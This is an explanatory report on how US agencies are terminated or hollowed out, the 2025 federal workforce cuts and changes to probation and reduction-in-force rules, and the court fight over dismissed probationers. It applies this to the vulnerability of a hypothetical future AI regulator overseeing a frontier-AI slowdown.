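# Political reversal of new government agencies and the exposure of their recent hires

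## How can a government undo an agency it has built?

A government agency is a public body with a defined task, a staff and a budget. It may license drugs, inspect mines, pay pensions or enforce rules on banks. Political reversal is when people who oppose an agency or its work gain power after its creation and undo it. They may terminate the agency, which means formally ending it by repeal, by order, or by merging it into another body so that it loses its name and functions. Or they may hollow it out, so that it still exists in law but lacks the staff, money or leadership to do its job. A hollowed-out agency still appears on official lists, so a count of closures can miss it.

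### What an agency rests on

How hard an agency is to abolish depends partly on who created it. A statutory agency is created by an act of the legislature and can be abolished only by another act. If a unit was instead created administratively, through an executive order or a departmental decision, the executive can close it without the legislature. President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, by executive order on 20 January 2025. It faded without a vote in Congress. That November, Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, said that DOGE no longer existed as a centralized entity, according to KSL's *Federal workforce drops to lowest level in at least a decade*.

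Many bodies are created partly by statute and partly by executive decision. Congress creates a department and lists some of its duties, and the secretary then arranges offices inside it, many of which appear in no statute (18F, a software team within the General Services Administration, was one such office). Executive Order 14210, which Trump signed on 11 February 2025 and the Federal Register published as *Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Workforce Optimization Initiative* (2025), required agencies to use this distinction when planning cuts. Agency heads had 30 days to report which statutes established their agency, or parts of it, as "statutorily required entities", and to discuss whether the agency or any of its parts should be eliminated or consolidated. They also had to prepare large-scale reductions in force (RIFs), the formal procedure for abolishing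 federal jobs, and give priority to cutting offices whose functions no statute or other law mandates.

Under that wording, an office's priority depends on whether a statute requires its work, not on how the office was created. An office that a secretary set up by memo could escape priority if it did work required by statute, while a team inside a statutory agency could receive priority if no law called for its work. A founding act that names an agency but barely defines its duties therefore offers little protection against this type of order.

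Most US agencies are funded through appropriations, the spending acts that Congress passes for each fiscal year. Some have their own source of money. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation collects premiums from banks, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees lenders, gets its money from the Federal Reserve. The president typically nominates the leaders of a statutory agency and the Senate confirms them, whether the agency has a single director or a commission whose members serve staggered terms. Some statutes add removal protection, which lets the president dismiss an official only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. The head of an administratively created unit normally reports to the department's secretary, who appoints that person without a Senate vote.

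### Five ways to undo an agency

Repeal is the most complete method and usually the slowest. Both chambers of Congress must pass a bill and the president must sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber must override a veto. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, so a new majority usually needs help from the party it has just beaten. Even after voting for repeal, Congress may give an agency years to wind down. It voted in 1978 to end the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had set air fares and routes, and the board closed at the start of 1985. A parliamentary government with a secure majority can move faster because it controls the chamber that votes. A unit created administratively can be abolished with a signature, which can take effect the same day.

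Deadlock protects an agency from repeal, because its founding act stands until someone changes it, but deadlock can also cut off the agency's money. An annual appropriation lapses unless both chambers and the president agree to renew it, so one determined chamber can refuse. Agency budgets are passed in large bills, however, and a refusal may also hold up money for many other bodies. In 1995 Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, its own advisory staff on science. The office closed that September, although Congress never repealed the act that founded it.

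A president has limited power to cut an agency's funding without Congress. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, the president can ask Congress to cancel money and can withhold it for 45 days of session while Congress considers the request. If Congress does not agree, the president must release the money. But a freeze can begin in a day, and a small agency may lose contracts and staff before the freeze ends.

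The executive can cut staff without a legislative vote, within the limits of employment law, and Order 14210 combined several ways to do so. It called for a plan under which each agency would hire no more than one person for every four who left. Agencies could not fill a career vacancy that their DOGE representative judged should stay empty, unless the agency head decided otherwise. Temporary staff and re-employed pensioners in areas that faced reductions in force had to leave. The order exempted functions related to public safety, immigration enforcement and law enforcement, and agency heads could exempt further posts on security grounds.

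How quickly a government can undo an agency depends on the tool. A hiring limit starts at once but shrinks the agency only as people leave. A reduction in force (RIF) takes months because it requires ranking employees and giving them notice. Employees still on probation can be dismissed within days, which is why the Trump administration began with mass dismissals of new staff in February 2025. The total effect within one year can be close to abolition. The US Agency for International Development went from 4,895 employees in December 2024 to 370 in December 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump’s first year back in office* (2026).

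A government can also merge an agency into another body. In the United States, merging statutory agencies generally takes an act of Congress, because presidents' standing power to submit reorganisation plans lapsed in 1984. In October 1998 Congress passed a law merging the US Information Agency into the State Department, and the merger took effect a year later. British prime ministers have more freedom to reorganise departments. Boris Johnson announced on 16 June 2020 that the Department for International Development would join the Foreign Office, and the combined department opened eleven weeks later, on 2 September. It can take several budget rounds for outsiders to tell whether a merged agency's work has survived.

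The remaining method leaves law, budget and headcount as they are. A president installs a head who opposes the agency's work, and the head stops it by withdrawing draft rules, dropping cases and leaving reports unsigned. A permanent head needs a majority in the Senate. Under the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, however, the president can often name an acting head on the day a post falls vacant, from among officials who already hold senior posts. (The act does not cover multi-member commissions, where new members must go through the Senate.)

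Courts offer limited help against a hostile agency head. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court has presumed that judges may not review an agency's decision not to enforce. Courts have been more willing to intervene when an agency head goes beyond inaction and openly dismantles the agency. In January 1973, President Nixon made Howard Phillips acting director of the Office of Economic Opportunity, the federal anti-poverty agency, to close it. In April, a federal judge ordered Phillips to stop.

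Methods that are easier to use also tend to be easier to reverse. If an agency's founding act is repealed, a later government must pass a new one to restore the agency. A president can install a hostile head in a day, but the next president can replace that head almost as quickly. Staff cuts are harder to classify, because one budget can restore the posts, but the specialists who held them may have settled into other jobs by then.

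### The 2025 cuts

Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden on 20 January 2025 and argued that the federal government was bloated and inefficient. Executive Order 14210 followed within weeks. KSL reports that cabinet secretaries were also told in those weeks to dismiss employees who were new to their roles. OPM's *Workforce Changes*, which runs to September 2026, shows 258,108 fewer federal employees than on inauguration day, or about one in nine of the 2.3 million employed at the end of 2024, though some military components have yet to submit complete data. Dismissals were only part of this. Another 141,084 people took the Deferred Resignation Program, which offered months of paid leave in return for a resignation, and hiring fell sharply. Pew Research Center counts 348,219 departures in 2025, up 80.8% on the year before, and 116,912 new hires, down 55.6%. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found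 a similar fall of nearly 256,000 at 22 large agencies between December 2024 and January 2026. Later figures may be harder to check, because OPM has disabled public access to two of its data dashboards while it reviews them, as Heckman (2026) reported in *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website to assess ‘extent’ of information*.

### Why the question arises for AI

In the debate over artificial intelligence, a pause is a deliberate, temporary stop or slowdown in developing the most capable AI systems, whether agreed or imposed. The best-known appeals of 2026 asked for a slowdown, or only for the means to achieve one. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Nolan (2026) described in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. It asked the US government to support an international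 effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of automated AI development, as quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities* points out that the statement calls only for the ability to brake, not for a stop or a pause. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, signed it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) then argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent the time on making the systems safe. He was proposing a slowdown, not a halt to training, and in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland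 (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

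Several of these proposals need a regulator. In the passages of Amodei's November outline that Lifland quotes, government agencies or testers they license would examine frontier models, and the government could block both commercial releases and internal training. A "qualified agency" could also lengthen a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a much stronger model to help build its successors. If Congress created such an agency in mid-2027, it would be about eighteen months old at the next presidential inauguration, on 20 January 2029. Some of its staff might have come from older agencies, but none would have worked at this one for longer than that, and the agency would have had little time to win over groups willing to defend it. A slowdown of one or two years might end before the agency had finished hiring. But Lifland thinks that many years of slowdown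 are necessary to make the risk very small, and a regulator overseeing a slowdown that long would have to survive at least one presidential election, probably more.

### Two claims about who goes first

The usual warning about an agency in this position is that whatever is new goes first. This combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that when a government makes cuts, recent hires lose their jobs earlier, or in greater proportion, than colleagues with longer service. The second is that young agencies are terminated or hollowed out sooner, or more often, than old ones. Either claim could be true without the other. The Department of Veterans Affairs is long established, but according to OPM it has 131,847 more employees than in fiscal year 2015, so an old agency can have many employees with short service. A regulator founded last year could fill its senior posts with civil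 servants who have twenty years' service.

The 2025 percentages alone don't settle the claim about staff, because they don't separate dismissals from reduced hiring. Workers with less than two years' experience fell from 16.2% of the federal workforce to 10.3% over the year, according to Pew Research Center. On its totals, that is a drop of roughly 160,000 people. But agencies also took on about 147,000 fewer people than in 2024, which would have shrunk the group considerably even without dismissals.

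The claims are also linked, which makes the second harder to test. Nearly everyone in a young agency may be a recent hire, so a government-wide cut to staff with short service would hit that agency hardest, even if the people who ordered the cut had no view about the agency. The test is harder still when one party founds an agency shortly before the other takes office. The agency is then both young and disliked, and its closure alone would not establish which was the reason.

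## Why are recent hires the easiest staff to dismiss?

US employment law makes recent hires easier to dismiss than longer-serving colleagues, whatever a government thinks of their work, because almost none of the procedures for removing tenured staff apply during probation. To remove a tenured civil servant for misconduct, an agency must normally give 30 days' written notice of its reasons, allow at least seven days for a reply and issue a written decision. The employee can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, where the agency must prove its case.

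### One year or two

A statute allows the president to set a probationary period for new hires. The idea has wide support, since a manager learns more from a year of someone's work than from an interview. The Partnership for Public Service (2026), a nonprofit that works on the civil service, calls probation a key part of hiring and performance management when agencies use it appropriately.

The length of probation depends on whether a job is in the competitive service or the excepted service. The competitive service covers jobs that agencies fill through open competition under OPM's rules, and new hires there serve one year of probation. The excepted service covers jobs outside those rules, including those of government lawyers and many specialists. Its equivalent of probation is the trial period, which lasts one year for veterans with hiring preference and usually two years for everyone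 else.

Until 2025, an agency that dismissed a probationer had to state in writing what it found wrong with the person's performance or conduct. If the reason dated from before the appointment, such as a false statement on the application, the agency also had to give advance notice and consider a reply. A probationer could appeal to the MSPB if the agency had skipped those steps, or if the dismissal was because of partisan politics or marital status. Gilbert Employment Law's *OPM Proposed Rule on Probationer Appeals* (2026) notes that such a case could involve discovery (the compulsory exchange of evidence) and a hearing, and could reach the courts. Probationers could not appeal just because they thought a manager had misjudged their work.

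Some people with long careers also count as probationary. First-time supervisors and managers serve another probation in the new role, but if they fail it, the agency must return them to a job at no lower grade and pay than the one they left, so they risk only the promotion. People who move between the two services can have less protection. A government lawyer with twelve years in the excepted service who takes a policy job in the competitive service may have to serve another year of probation, because earlier service generally counts only if it was in the same agency and line of work.

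A lawyer on probation may still have full appeal rights. In *McCormick v. Department of the Air Force* (2002), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for most federal employment cases, held that a competitive-service employee with a year of current continuous service has those rights even while on probation. A personnel database may list both the lawyer and a graduate hired last month as probationary, although only the graduate is easy to dismiss.

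### A job that ends unless someone signs

Before April 2025, probationers became permanent at the end of their probation if their manager did nothing. Executive Order 14284, which Trump signed on 24 April 2025, ended that automatic step, as PolicyRisk's *New Rule Makes Federal Probation a Real Make-or-Break Period* (2025) explains. The job now ends with the probation period unless the agency certifies in writing, during the last 30 days, that keeping the person would advance the public interest. The employee bears the burden of showing that it would. The agency may consider the person's performance and conduct, its own needs, and whether employing the person would advance its organisational goals.

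OPM carried out the order two months later through *Strengthening Probationary Periods in the Federal Service* (2025), which rescinded the old regulations. According to FEDweek's *OPM Finalizes Management-Friendly Rules on Probationary Employees*, agencies no longer have to list a dismissed probationer's deficiencies and must give only the date the job ends. The rule also abolished the MSPB appeal without a public comment period, and Gilbert Employment Law notes that OPM left open whether anything would replace the appeal.

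The new default matters most when an agency's leadership changes. A hostile head no longer has to find fault with recent hires to dismiss them, and could remove every employee who was on a one-year probation at the start of a year by leaving certificates unsigned for that year. A friendly head can also lose employees if their certificates aren't signed on time.

A new leader can also change an agency's goals. Under OPM guidance of September 2026, agencies are to use the probation rules, not reduction in force (RIF) procedures, to dismiss a probationer whose continued employment does not advance the agency's organisational goals. A new head who turned an inspection agency towards promoting the industry could plausibly use that ground to dismiss inspectors in their first year. Probationers dismissed in 2025 are disputing the choice of procedure in the Federal Circuit, where Gupta Wessler's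 *Brief of Petitioners* (2026) argues that mass dismissals to cut headcount are RIFs, whatever an agency calls them.

### Who goes first in a reduction in force

Tenured staff can lose their jobs in a reduction in force (RIF) without having done anything wrong. The agency first defines a competitive area, the unit or place within which people compete for the remaining jobs. It then groups interchangeable posts there into competitive levels, ranks the people in each level and releases the lowest-ranked first. Since 1944, according to OPM's *Reduction in Force Appeals* (2026), Congress has required the ranking to give "due effect" to tenure, veterans' preference, length of service and performance. The statute does not set a full formula, so OPM can change much of the ranking by regulation.

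Until September 2026, agencies making layoffs ranked staff first by tenure. Group I held career employees who had finished probation. Group II held probationers and career-conditional employees, who typically have less than three years' service, according to PolicyRisk's *Federal Agencies Must Now Explicitly Approve Workers Before Permanency*. Group III held people on term and similar appointments. An agency had to release everyone in Group III before anyone in Group II, and everyone in Group II before anyone in Group I. Within each group, veterans ranked above non-veterans, and staff were then ranked by length of service. Performance ratings counted as extra years of service, from 12 for an average of "fully successful" to 20 for "outstanding".

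OPM has since changed that order. *Final Regulations on Reduction in Force* (Kupor, 2026) sets out the new rules, which apply to RIF notices issued from 2 September 2026. Competitive and excepted staff go on separate registers. Each of an employee's last three ratings earns 7 points for level 5, 5 for level 4, 3 for level 3 and nothing below that. Veterans get 3 more points, or 5 if they have a service-connected disability rated at 30% or more. The total decides the ranking, tenure breaks ties, and length of service breaks any ties that remain. The ranking excludes staff on initial probation.

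The invented register below shows how both sets of rules apply to the same five people, all in one competitive level of the competitive service.

| Employee | Status | Years of service | Veteran | Recent ratings | Released under the old rules | Points under the new rules | Released under the new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Career | 22 | No | 3, 3, 3 | Fourth | 9 | First |
| Ben | Career | 8 | Yes | 3, 3, 3 | Fifth | 12 | Second |
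| Cho | Career | 6 | No | 5, 5, 5 | Third | 21 | Fourth |
| Dev | Career-conditional, past probation | 2 | No | 5, 4 | Second | 18 | Third |
| Eli | On probation | 0.5 | No | None | First | Not ranked | Whenever the agency chooses |

Under the old rules, Eli and Dev lose their jobs first because they are in Group II, and Dev's good ratings cannot move him out of that group. Ana ranks above Cho because her 22 years of service and 12 points for performance total 34, while Cho's 6 and 20 total 26. Under the new rules, Ana is dismissed first, despite having the longest service. Dev has only two ratings, so the agency uses their average, 6 points, for the missing one, which gives him 18. The agency can dismiss Eli before anyone else, or keep him and dismiss Ana.

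An example in OPM's guidance has a similar result. The first person released is a career employee with service since 2016 and ratings of 5, 5 and 3. Two veterans with service since 2023 and lower ratings keep their jobs because their preference points put them one point ahead.

The usual warning that recent hires go first no longer describes a reduction in force (RIF) very well. Recent hires who have finished probation can now outrank colleagues with decades of service. For those still on probation, the outcome depends on whether the agency's head wants to keep their team. The head can spare a new team's probationers while releasing longer-serving staff elsewhere, or dismiss the probationers without ranking anyone.

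In its proposal *Reduction in Force* (2026), OPM said it wanted a more "merit-based" system that puts performance ahead of tenure and length of service. The drawback is that managers gain influence over the ranking, because they write the ratings but can't change start dates. The system uses three ratings from the past four years, which limits what a new agency head can do in the first year. That limit is weakest for recent staff. If an employee has only one rating, the agency multiplies it by three, so one manager's opinion can settle that employee's place. Veterans may also bring a legal challenge to the ranking. The reduction-in-force statute entitles a preference-eligible veteran with acceptable ratings to stay ahead of other competing employees, but under the new points system a non-veteran with better ratings can rank higher.

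Ranking protects nobody when an agency closes a whole competitive area. The agency does not have to draw up a register if it will abolish every post in the area within 180 days. It can define an area as any clearly distinct unit on its organisation chart. However, OPM must approve any area created or materially changed within 90 days before the notices, and the guidance forbids drawing boundaries to target employees. A self-contained new office could easily meet the definition. Its staff would normally get 60 days' notice if they had finished probation, or at least 30 if OPM approved a shorter period.

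### Appeals move to OPM

The ranking was one of four rules that OPM finalised on 31 July 2026 and published on 3 August. The other three moved appeals over RIFs, probation and suitability actions from the MSPB to OPM, according to Government Executive's *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals*. In a suitability action, the government finds someone's character or conduct unfit for federal work. The MSPB will finish the cases it already has.

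Previously, an administrative judge at the Merit Systems Protection Board heard an employee's appeal of a reduction in force, the three-member board could review the decision, and the losing side could appeal to the Federal Circuit. Now a unit of the Office of Personnel Management decides, and the agency's director can reopen the decision before it becomes final. Employees can no longer take the final decision to a federal court, according to Government Executive.

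OPM proposed the rule for probationers on 30 December 2025 and kept its main features in the final version, *Streamlining Probationary and Trial Period Appeals* (2026). OPM holds there that the April 2025 order had already made the old MSPB procedure inoperative. On that view, the rule restored an appeal, though before a different adjudicator. The grounds for appeal are again partisan politics, marital status, and failure to follow the required procedure when dismissing someone for reasons that predate the appointment.

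Only four groups can appeal their dismissal to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), according to its guidance *Streamlining Probationary and Trial Period Appeals*. They are competitive-service staff with less than a year of current continuous service, new supervisors and managers, certain emergency appointees in their first year, and veterans in the first year of a special recruitment appointment. Most people on two-year trial periods in the excepted service therefore cannot appeal to OPM. Those who can appeal have 30 days to file and must prove their case without discovery. If they win, OPM can order reinstatement with back pay.

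OPM (2026) promises an initial decision within 60 days in probation cases and 120 days in reduction-in-force cases. It will decide from the written record and hold a hearing only when the record cannot settle an important factual dispute, including one over a witness's credibility.

OPM's main practical argument is speed. Kupor wrote that the MSPB's backlog stretched to months and sometimes years, which was bad for both employees and agencies. OPM adds that the MSPB resolved only 55.8% of its cases within 120 days in fiscal year 2025. But that year was unusual, and the delays were partly the result of the president's own decisions. The board had almost cleared an earlier backlog by October 2024. It then received thousands of appeals after the 2025 cuts, as MeriTalk reported. It also lacked a quorum, because Trump fired one of its three members, Cathy Harris, in February 2025 and another retired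 that month at the end of his term, according to Government Executive.

OPM also argues that agencies avoid reductions in force (RIFs) because appeals are a burden. Only 2,029 federal employees went through a RIF between 2014 and 2024, according to OPM, while private employers laid off or discharged an average of more than 1.7 million people a month. The comparison is weak because the private figure includes people dismissed for cause and comes from a far larger workforce.

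OPM's legal argument is stronger. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 split the old Civil Service Commission into OPM, which makes personnel policy, and the MSPB, which hears appeals. But for most employees, the MSPB's power over RIF appeals comes from OPM's regulations, not the act, and OPM says it can therefore take that power back. Raymond Limon, a former MSPB member, told Government Executive that this defeats the purpose of the split. He pointed out that in 1980 Congress let foreign service officers take RIF cases to the MSPB, which suggests that Congress expected the board to hear such cases but doesn't show that the 1978 act required it to.

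Critics have a better case on independence. As House Oversight Democrats argued in a letter to Kupor, Congress meant OPM to advocate for the president's personnel policies and the MSPB to judge cases independently. Kupor calls the new process "structurally independent" because separate staff handle appeals and OPM bars private contacts with them about a case. But those staff work for the agency that writes the rules, under a director whom the president can dismiss. Limon also objects that employees lose the chance to cross-examine witnesses before a trained judge, and calls the new procedure "a paper exercise". By OPM's count, 99% of about 1,250 public comments on the RIF appeals rule opposed it, though commenters are rarely a representative sample.

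For probationers, the change in who hears appeals matters less than the narrow grounds for appeal, which also kept most of their complaints out of the Merit Systems Protection Board. Tenured staff lose more from the change, because a reduction-in-force appeal can challenge whether the agency applied the rules correctly, and that question will no longer reach a court.

### How much of a growing agency is on probation

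The weak protection of recent hires affects some agencies more than others. The figures below are rough estimates of the difference, calculated with a simple model rather than taken from personnel records.

Suppose an agency's staff grows at a continuous rate g a year and loses a share a of its people each year. With N employees, it must hire at a rate of (g + a)N a year to replace leavers and keep growing. People hired u years ago joined when the agency was smaller by a factor of exp(−gu), and a share exp(−au) of them is still there. Adding up everyone hired within the probation period of p years, and dividing by N, gives:

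Share on probation = ∫₀ᵖ (g + a) exp(−(g + a)u) du = 1 − exp(−(g + a)p)

A stable agency (g = 0) with 6% annual attrition (a = 0.06) has 5.8% of its staff on probation if probation lasts one year, and 11.3% if it lasts two. An agency that doubles in size every year (g = 0.693) and has 10% attrition (a = 0.10) has 54.8% of its staff on probation if probation lasts one year, and 79.5% if it lasts two. With 6% attrition and two-year probation, growth of about a third a year is enough to put half the staff on probation.

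The formula assumes that growth and attrition have been steady for at least p years, that new and old staff leave at the same rate, and that every hire starts a new probation. The last two assumptions tend to make the result too high. As a rough check, Pew Research Center's figures imply about 263,000 federal hires in 2024, or 11.4% of a workforce of 2.3 million. At that rate the formula puts about 20% of staff in their first two years, while Pew found 16.2%. Recruits who leave early and former employees who return with earlier service could explain much of the gap. Transfers can matter more in a new agency. If a quarter of its hires transfer in with probation already completed, the 54.8% falls to about 41%.

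The formula can err the other way for an agency younger than its probation period. An AI regulator that opened in mid-2027 and hired outsiders on two-year probation would have nearly all of them on probation at the January 2029 inauguration, even if it had grown slowly.

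## What happened to the probationary employees dismissed in 2025?

In February 2025, federal agencies dismissed about 25,000 probationary employees. The best account of how they did it is Judge William Alsup's *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), which reviews the emails between the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) and other agencies. Alsup, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, issued the order in *AFGE v. OPM*, a suit by the American Federation of Government Employees, other unions, several nonprofits and the State of Washington.

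### From a list to a deadline

On inauguration day, 20 January, OPM's acting director, Charles Ezell, gave agencies four days to send in a list of all their probationary employees and told them to decide promptly whom to keep. OPM later asked for updates as often as once a day, with an explanation for anyone an agency wanted to keep. Trump officials said probationary employees were easy targets because they lacked full civil service protection and years of critical experience, according to The Washington Times (2025).

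On 12 February OPM told agencies to carry out the dismissals by the end of the next day, and on 14 February it moved the deadline to 17 February. Agencies could spare their best performers in "mission critical" roles, so whether an employee was spared depended largely on the job. But in the template letter OPM supplied, the agency told the employee it had found, "based on your performance", that keeping them would not be in the public interest. OPM told agencies they had to cite poor performance or conduct, even if no earlier evaluation had found any.

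An agency that wanted to keep its recent hires had to persuade OPM. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and had 435 staff, decided on 24 January to keep all 20 of its probationers. On 5 February its chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to OPM again, explaining that 19 of the 20 were working on the air collision near Washington, a crash in Philadelphia or the collapse of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. Noah Peters, an OPM adviser, then agreed to exempt them. OPM also exempted the Justice Department's lawyers, partly because the White House needed them to defend its executive orders, and the department kept all of its roughly 10,500 probationers. Officials at the National Science Foundation, which funds research, told their staff that they had chosen to keep every probationer until OPM directed otherwise late on Friday 14 February. The foundation dismissed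 most of its probationers the following Tuesday.

Alsup put the number of dismissed probationers at 25,406. Just over half worked for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which dismissed 7,315, or the Department of Agriculture, which dismissed 5,714, according to CBS News' *Court records show how many federal workers were fired and rehired*. *Federal Agencies Say They Fired 25,000 New Staff Under Trump* (Rozen, 2025) reported that the Treasury, which includes the IRS, dismissed 7% of its entire workforce and Agriculture 6%. The Commerce Department dismissed only 791 of its roughly 9,000 probationers.

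Probationary employees were the first target, but most of them kept their jobs. Pew Research Center's figures imply that about 370,000 federal employees had less than two years' service at the end of 2024, and the February dismissals equal about 7% of that number. That group shrank by 160,000 over the year, and the dismissals could account for at most a sixth of the decline. Reduced hiring probably explains much more of it.

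The Treasury and Agriculture are old departments, and most of their staff had tenure. An agency that had been doubling in size each year would have had more than half its staff on probation. Without exemptions, the same instruction could have removed most of its workforce in a week.

### Advice or instruction?

The government defended the dismissals as an ordinary use of probation, the last stage of selection. It noted that in December 2023, under President Biden, OPM had also advised managers to make a deliberate decision about each probationer and let unsuitable people go. It said OPM had again only offered guidance, and agencies had used "their own authority to hire, retain, and terminate employees", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Office Illegally Directed Worker Firings, Judge Rules*. Its lawyers cited the Justice Department, which had dismissed no probationers, as evidence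 that agencies had a choice.

Alsup rejected this account on 12 September 2025, largely because of how the exemptions worked. Homendy's January decision would have been final if the NTSB had been free to decide, but she had to write again and wait for OPM to agree. The 2023 guidance had set no deadline for dismissals, required no daily lists and provided no template letter. The government also quoted Peters as writing that agencies could exempt whomever they wanted from the president's directive to shrink the workforce. Alsup found that Peters's email mentioned no such directive, and he called the government's version a fabrication. Peters had been discussing optional exemptions for groups such as disabled veterans and interns.

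Alsup began with the statutes that let each agency head hire and dismiss that agency's staff. OPM may recommend policies on dismissal, but the only power the government could identify for it to order dismissals at other agencies covers people it finds unsuitable for federal employment, and it had made no such findings. Alsup therefore concluded that OPM had taken over a power that Congress gave to agency heads. He also held the directive arbitrary because OPM told agencies to give performance as the reason for the dismissals, yet the government's record mentioned no failing by anyone dismissed under it.

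The evidence that OPM set the default is strong, since Alsup relied on records that the government chose to submit. How much discretion agencies kept is less clear. Commerce retained nine in ten of its probationers, so someone almost certainly read "mission critical" generously. But even a complete win on OPM's role protects agencies from OPM more than it protects probationers from dismissal, because Alsup left every agency free to dismiss people if it made the decision itself, avoided OPM's template and otherwise followed the law.

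### Reinstated, but mostly on leave

The plaintiffs sued on 19 February, two days after OPM's final deadline, and by the end of the month Alsup had found the directive likely unlawful. On 3 March the NSF rehired nearly all the probationers it had dismissed on 18 February, according to a memorandum by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025). The NSF had originally wanted to keep them.

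Two judges ordered much larger reinstatements on 13 March. Alsup's order covered six departments, including Treasury, Agriculture and Defense, and the government said it would have to reinstate more than 16,000 people to comply. In Maryland, Judge James Bredar gave a similar order to 18 agencies in a suit by 19 states and the District of Columbia. According to Bloomberg Government's *Fired Workers at 18 Agencies Reinstated in Court Blow to Trump* (2025), he found that the agencies had not assessed employees' performance individually and concluded that the dismissals were really reductions in force. FedScoop's *Agencies that fired 25,000 federal workers comply with court-ordered reinstatements* explains that an agency must notify the state before a reduction in force that affects at least 50 people in one competitive area, and the states had received no notice.

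According to FedScoop's figures, by 17 March the 18 agencies had offered reinstatement to at least 21,424 of the 24,813 people they had dismissed. The table below shows what some of the agencies told Bredar's court.

| Agency | Probationers dismissed | Position on 17 March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | 7,613 | IRS had emailed reinstatement notices to 6,387 of its 7,315 |
| Agriculture | 5,714 | All reinstated by 12 March, after a separate MSPB ruling |
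| Health and Human Services | 3,248 | Notices sent to all |
| Interior | 1,712 | About 90% rehired |
| Veterans Affairs | 1,683 | All reinstated |
| Commerce | 791 | 27 reinstated for operational reasons, 764 sent notices |
| Energy | 555 | All dismissals cancelled |
| Homeland Security | 313 | Department moving staff onto paid leave |
| Housing and Urban Development | 312 | 13 fully reinstated, 299 in progress |
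| Agency for International Development | 270 | All told of reinstatement, on leave |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | 117 | All reinstated, on leave |

These figures overstate how many people went back to work. Most of those reinstated were put on paid leave, according to CBS News. Justice Department lawyers described this as a step towards full duty, but agencies also had reasons to wait. One official told Bredar under oath that it would be "extremely difficult" to give people new work while the courts were still deciding their status, News From The States reported. Commerce warned its staff in a letter that it might restore their dismissals from the original date if the government won, which gave them a strong reason to keep looking for other jobs.

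The reinstatement orders lasted less than four weeks. On 8 April the Supreme Court suspended Alsup's order, which he had based only on the claims of nine nonprofits, because it held that these groups lacked standing, according to the ABA Journal's *Nonprofits that challenged mass firings didn't have standing, Supreme Court says*. Standing requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy, as the Congressional Research Service explains. The nonprofits had argued that the dismissals would disrupt services their members relied on. The U.S. Office of Personnel Management countered in its *Reply in Support of Application to Stay the Injunction* (2025) that those members might benefit from only "some unspecified fraction" of the employees' work. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson dissented.

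The next day the Fourth Circuit (2025) voted 2–1 to suspend Bredar's order. By then Bredar had extended it to 20 agencies but limited reinstatement to people who lived or worked in the places that had sued. Neither appellate decision settled whether the dismissals were lawful (Michigan Public, *Appeals court clears the way for Trump to fire probationary federal workers*, 2025). Agencies could now dismiss the same people again, and some did.

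There seems to be no final count of the employees who returned, or reliable total of those who returned and then lost their jobs again. The March reports suggest that offers of reinstatement could far outnumber actual returns. The Department of Commerce and the Department of Housing and Urban Development had together dismissed 1,103 people and listed only 40 as reinstated outright. The others had notices or were waiting for the process to finish.

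### Nowhere else to go

The government argued that disputes over federal jobs belonged before the specialist bodies Congress had created for them, not in an ordinary court. One of these bodies, the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates unlawful personnel practices, took up the case of the probationary employees dismissed from the Department of Agriculture. Another, the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), gave all 5,714 their jobs back for 45 days.

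But Trump had already moved to replace the officials who ran these bodies. He dismissed the special counsel, Hampton Dellinger, on 7 February. Courts temporarily reinstated Dellinger, but he resigned after an appeals court suspended his reinstatement. By May the Office of Special Counsel, under an acting head who was also the US trade representative, was arguing that agencies that had not dismissed large numbers of probationers had failed in their duty to screen them. The MSPB had lost its quorum after Trump dismissed Cathy Harris. On the day he dismissed Harris, he also dismissed the chair of the Federal Labor Relations Authority, which hears disputes between agencies and unions. The authority decided one matter in July 2025, down from six in July 2024.

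Alsup described these changes in his September ruling, but his jurisdiction did not depend on them. He held that the unions could sue in his court because they were challenging one instruction from OPM to the whole government, not thousands of separate dismissals. Unlike the nonprofits, the unions could show that they were losing dues and that nearly all the agencies they had named had dismissed union members. Alsup had already accepted the unions' standing when he issued a second, more limited injunction after the Supreme Court suspended the first.

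### Unlawful, without reinstatement

On 8 September 2025, a divided Fourth Circuit panel ordered the lower court to dismiss the Maryland suit (Judge Wilkinson, *State of Maryland v. USDA*, 2025). The states had no standing, so the government did not have to rehire anyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *States Lose Bid to Stop Trump Firing Probationary Workers* (2025).

Four days later Alsup found the dismissals unlawful but did not order reinstatement. He wrote that he would normally have set aside OPM's directive and returned people to their posts, but the Supreme Court had made clear that it would overrule such orders, and "too much water has now passed under the bridge". Many of the employees had found other jobs, and agencies had reorganised so heavily that many of the posts no longer existed.

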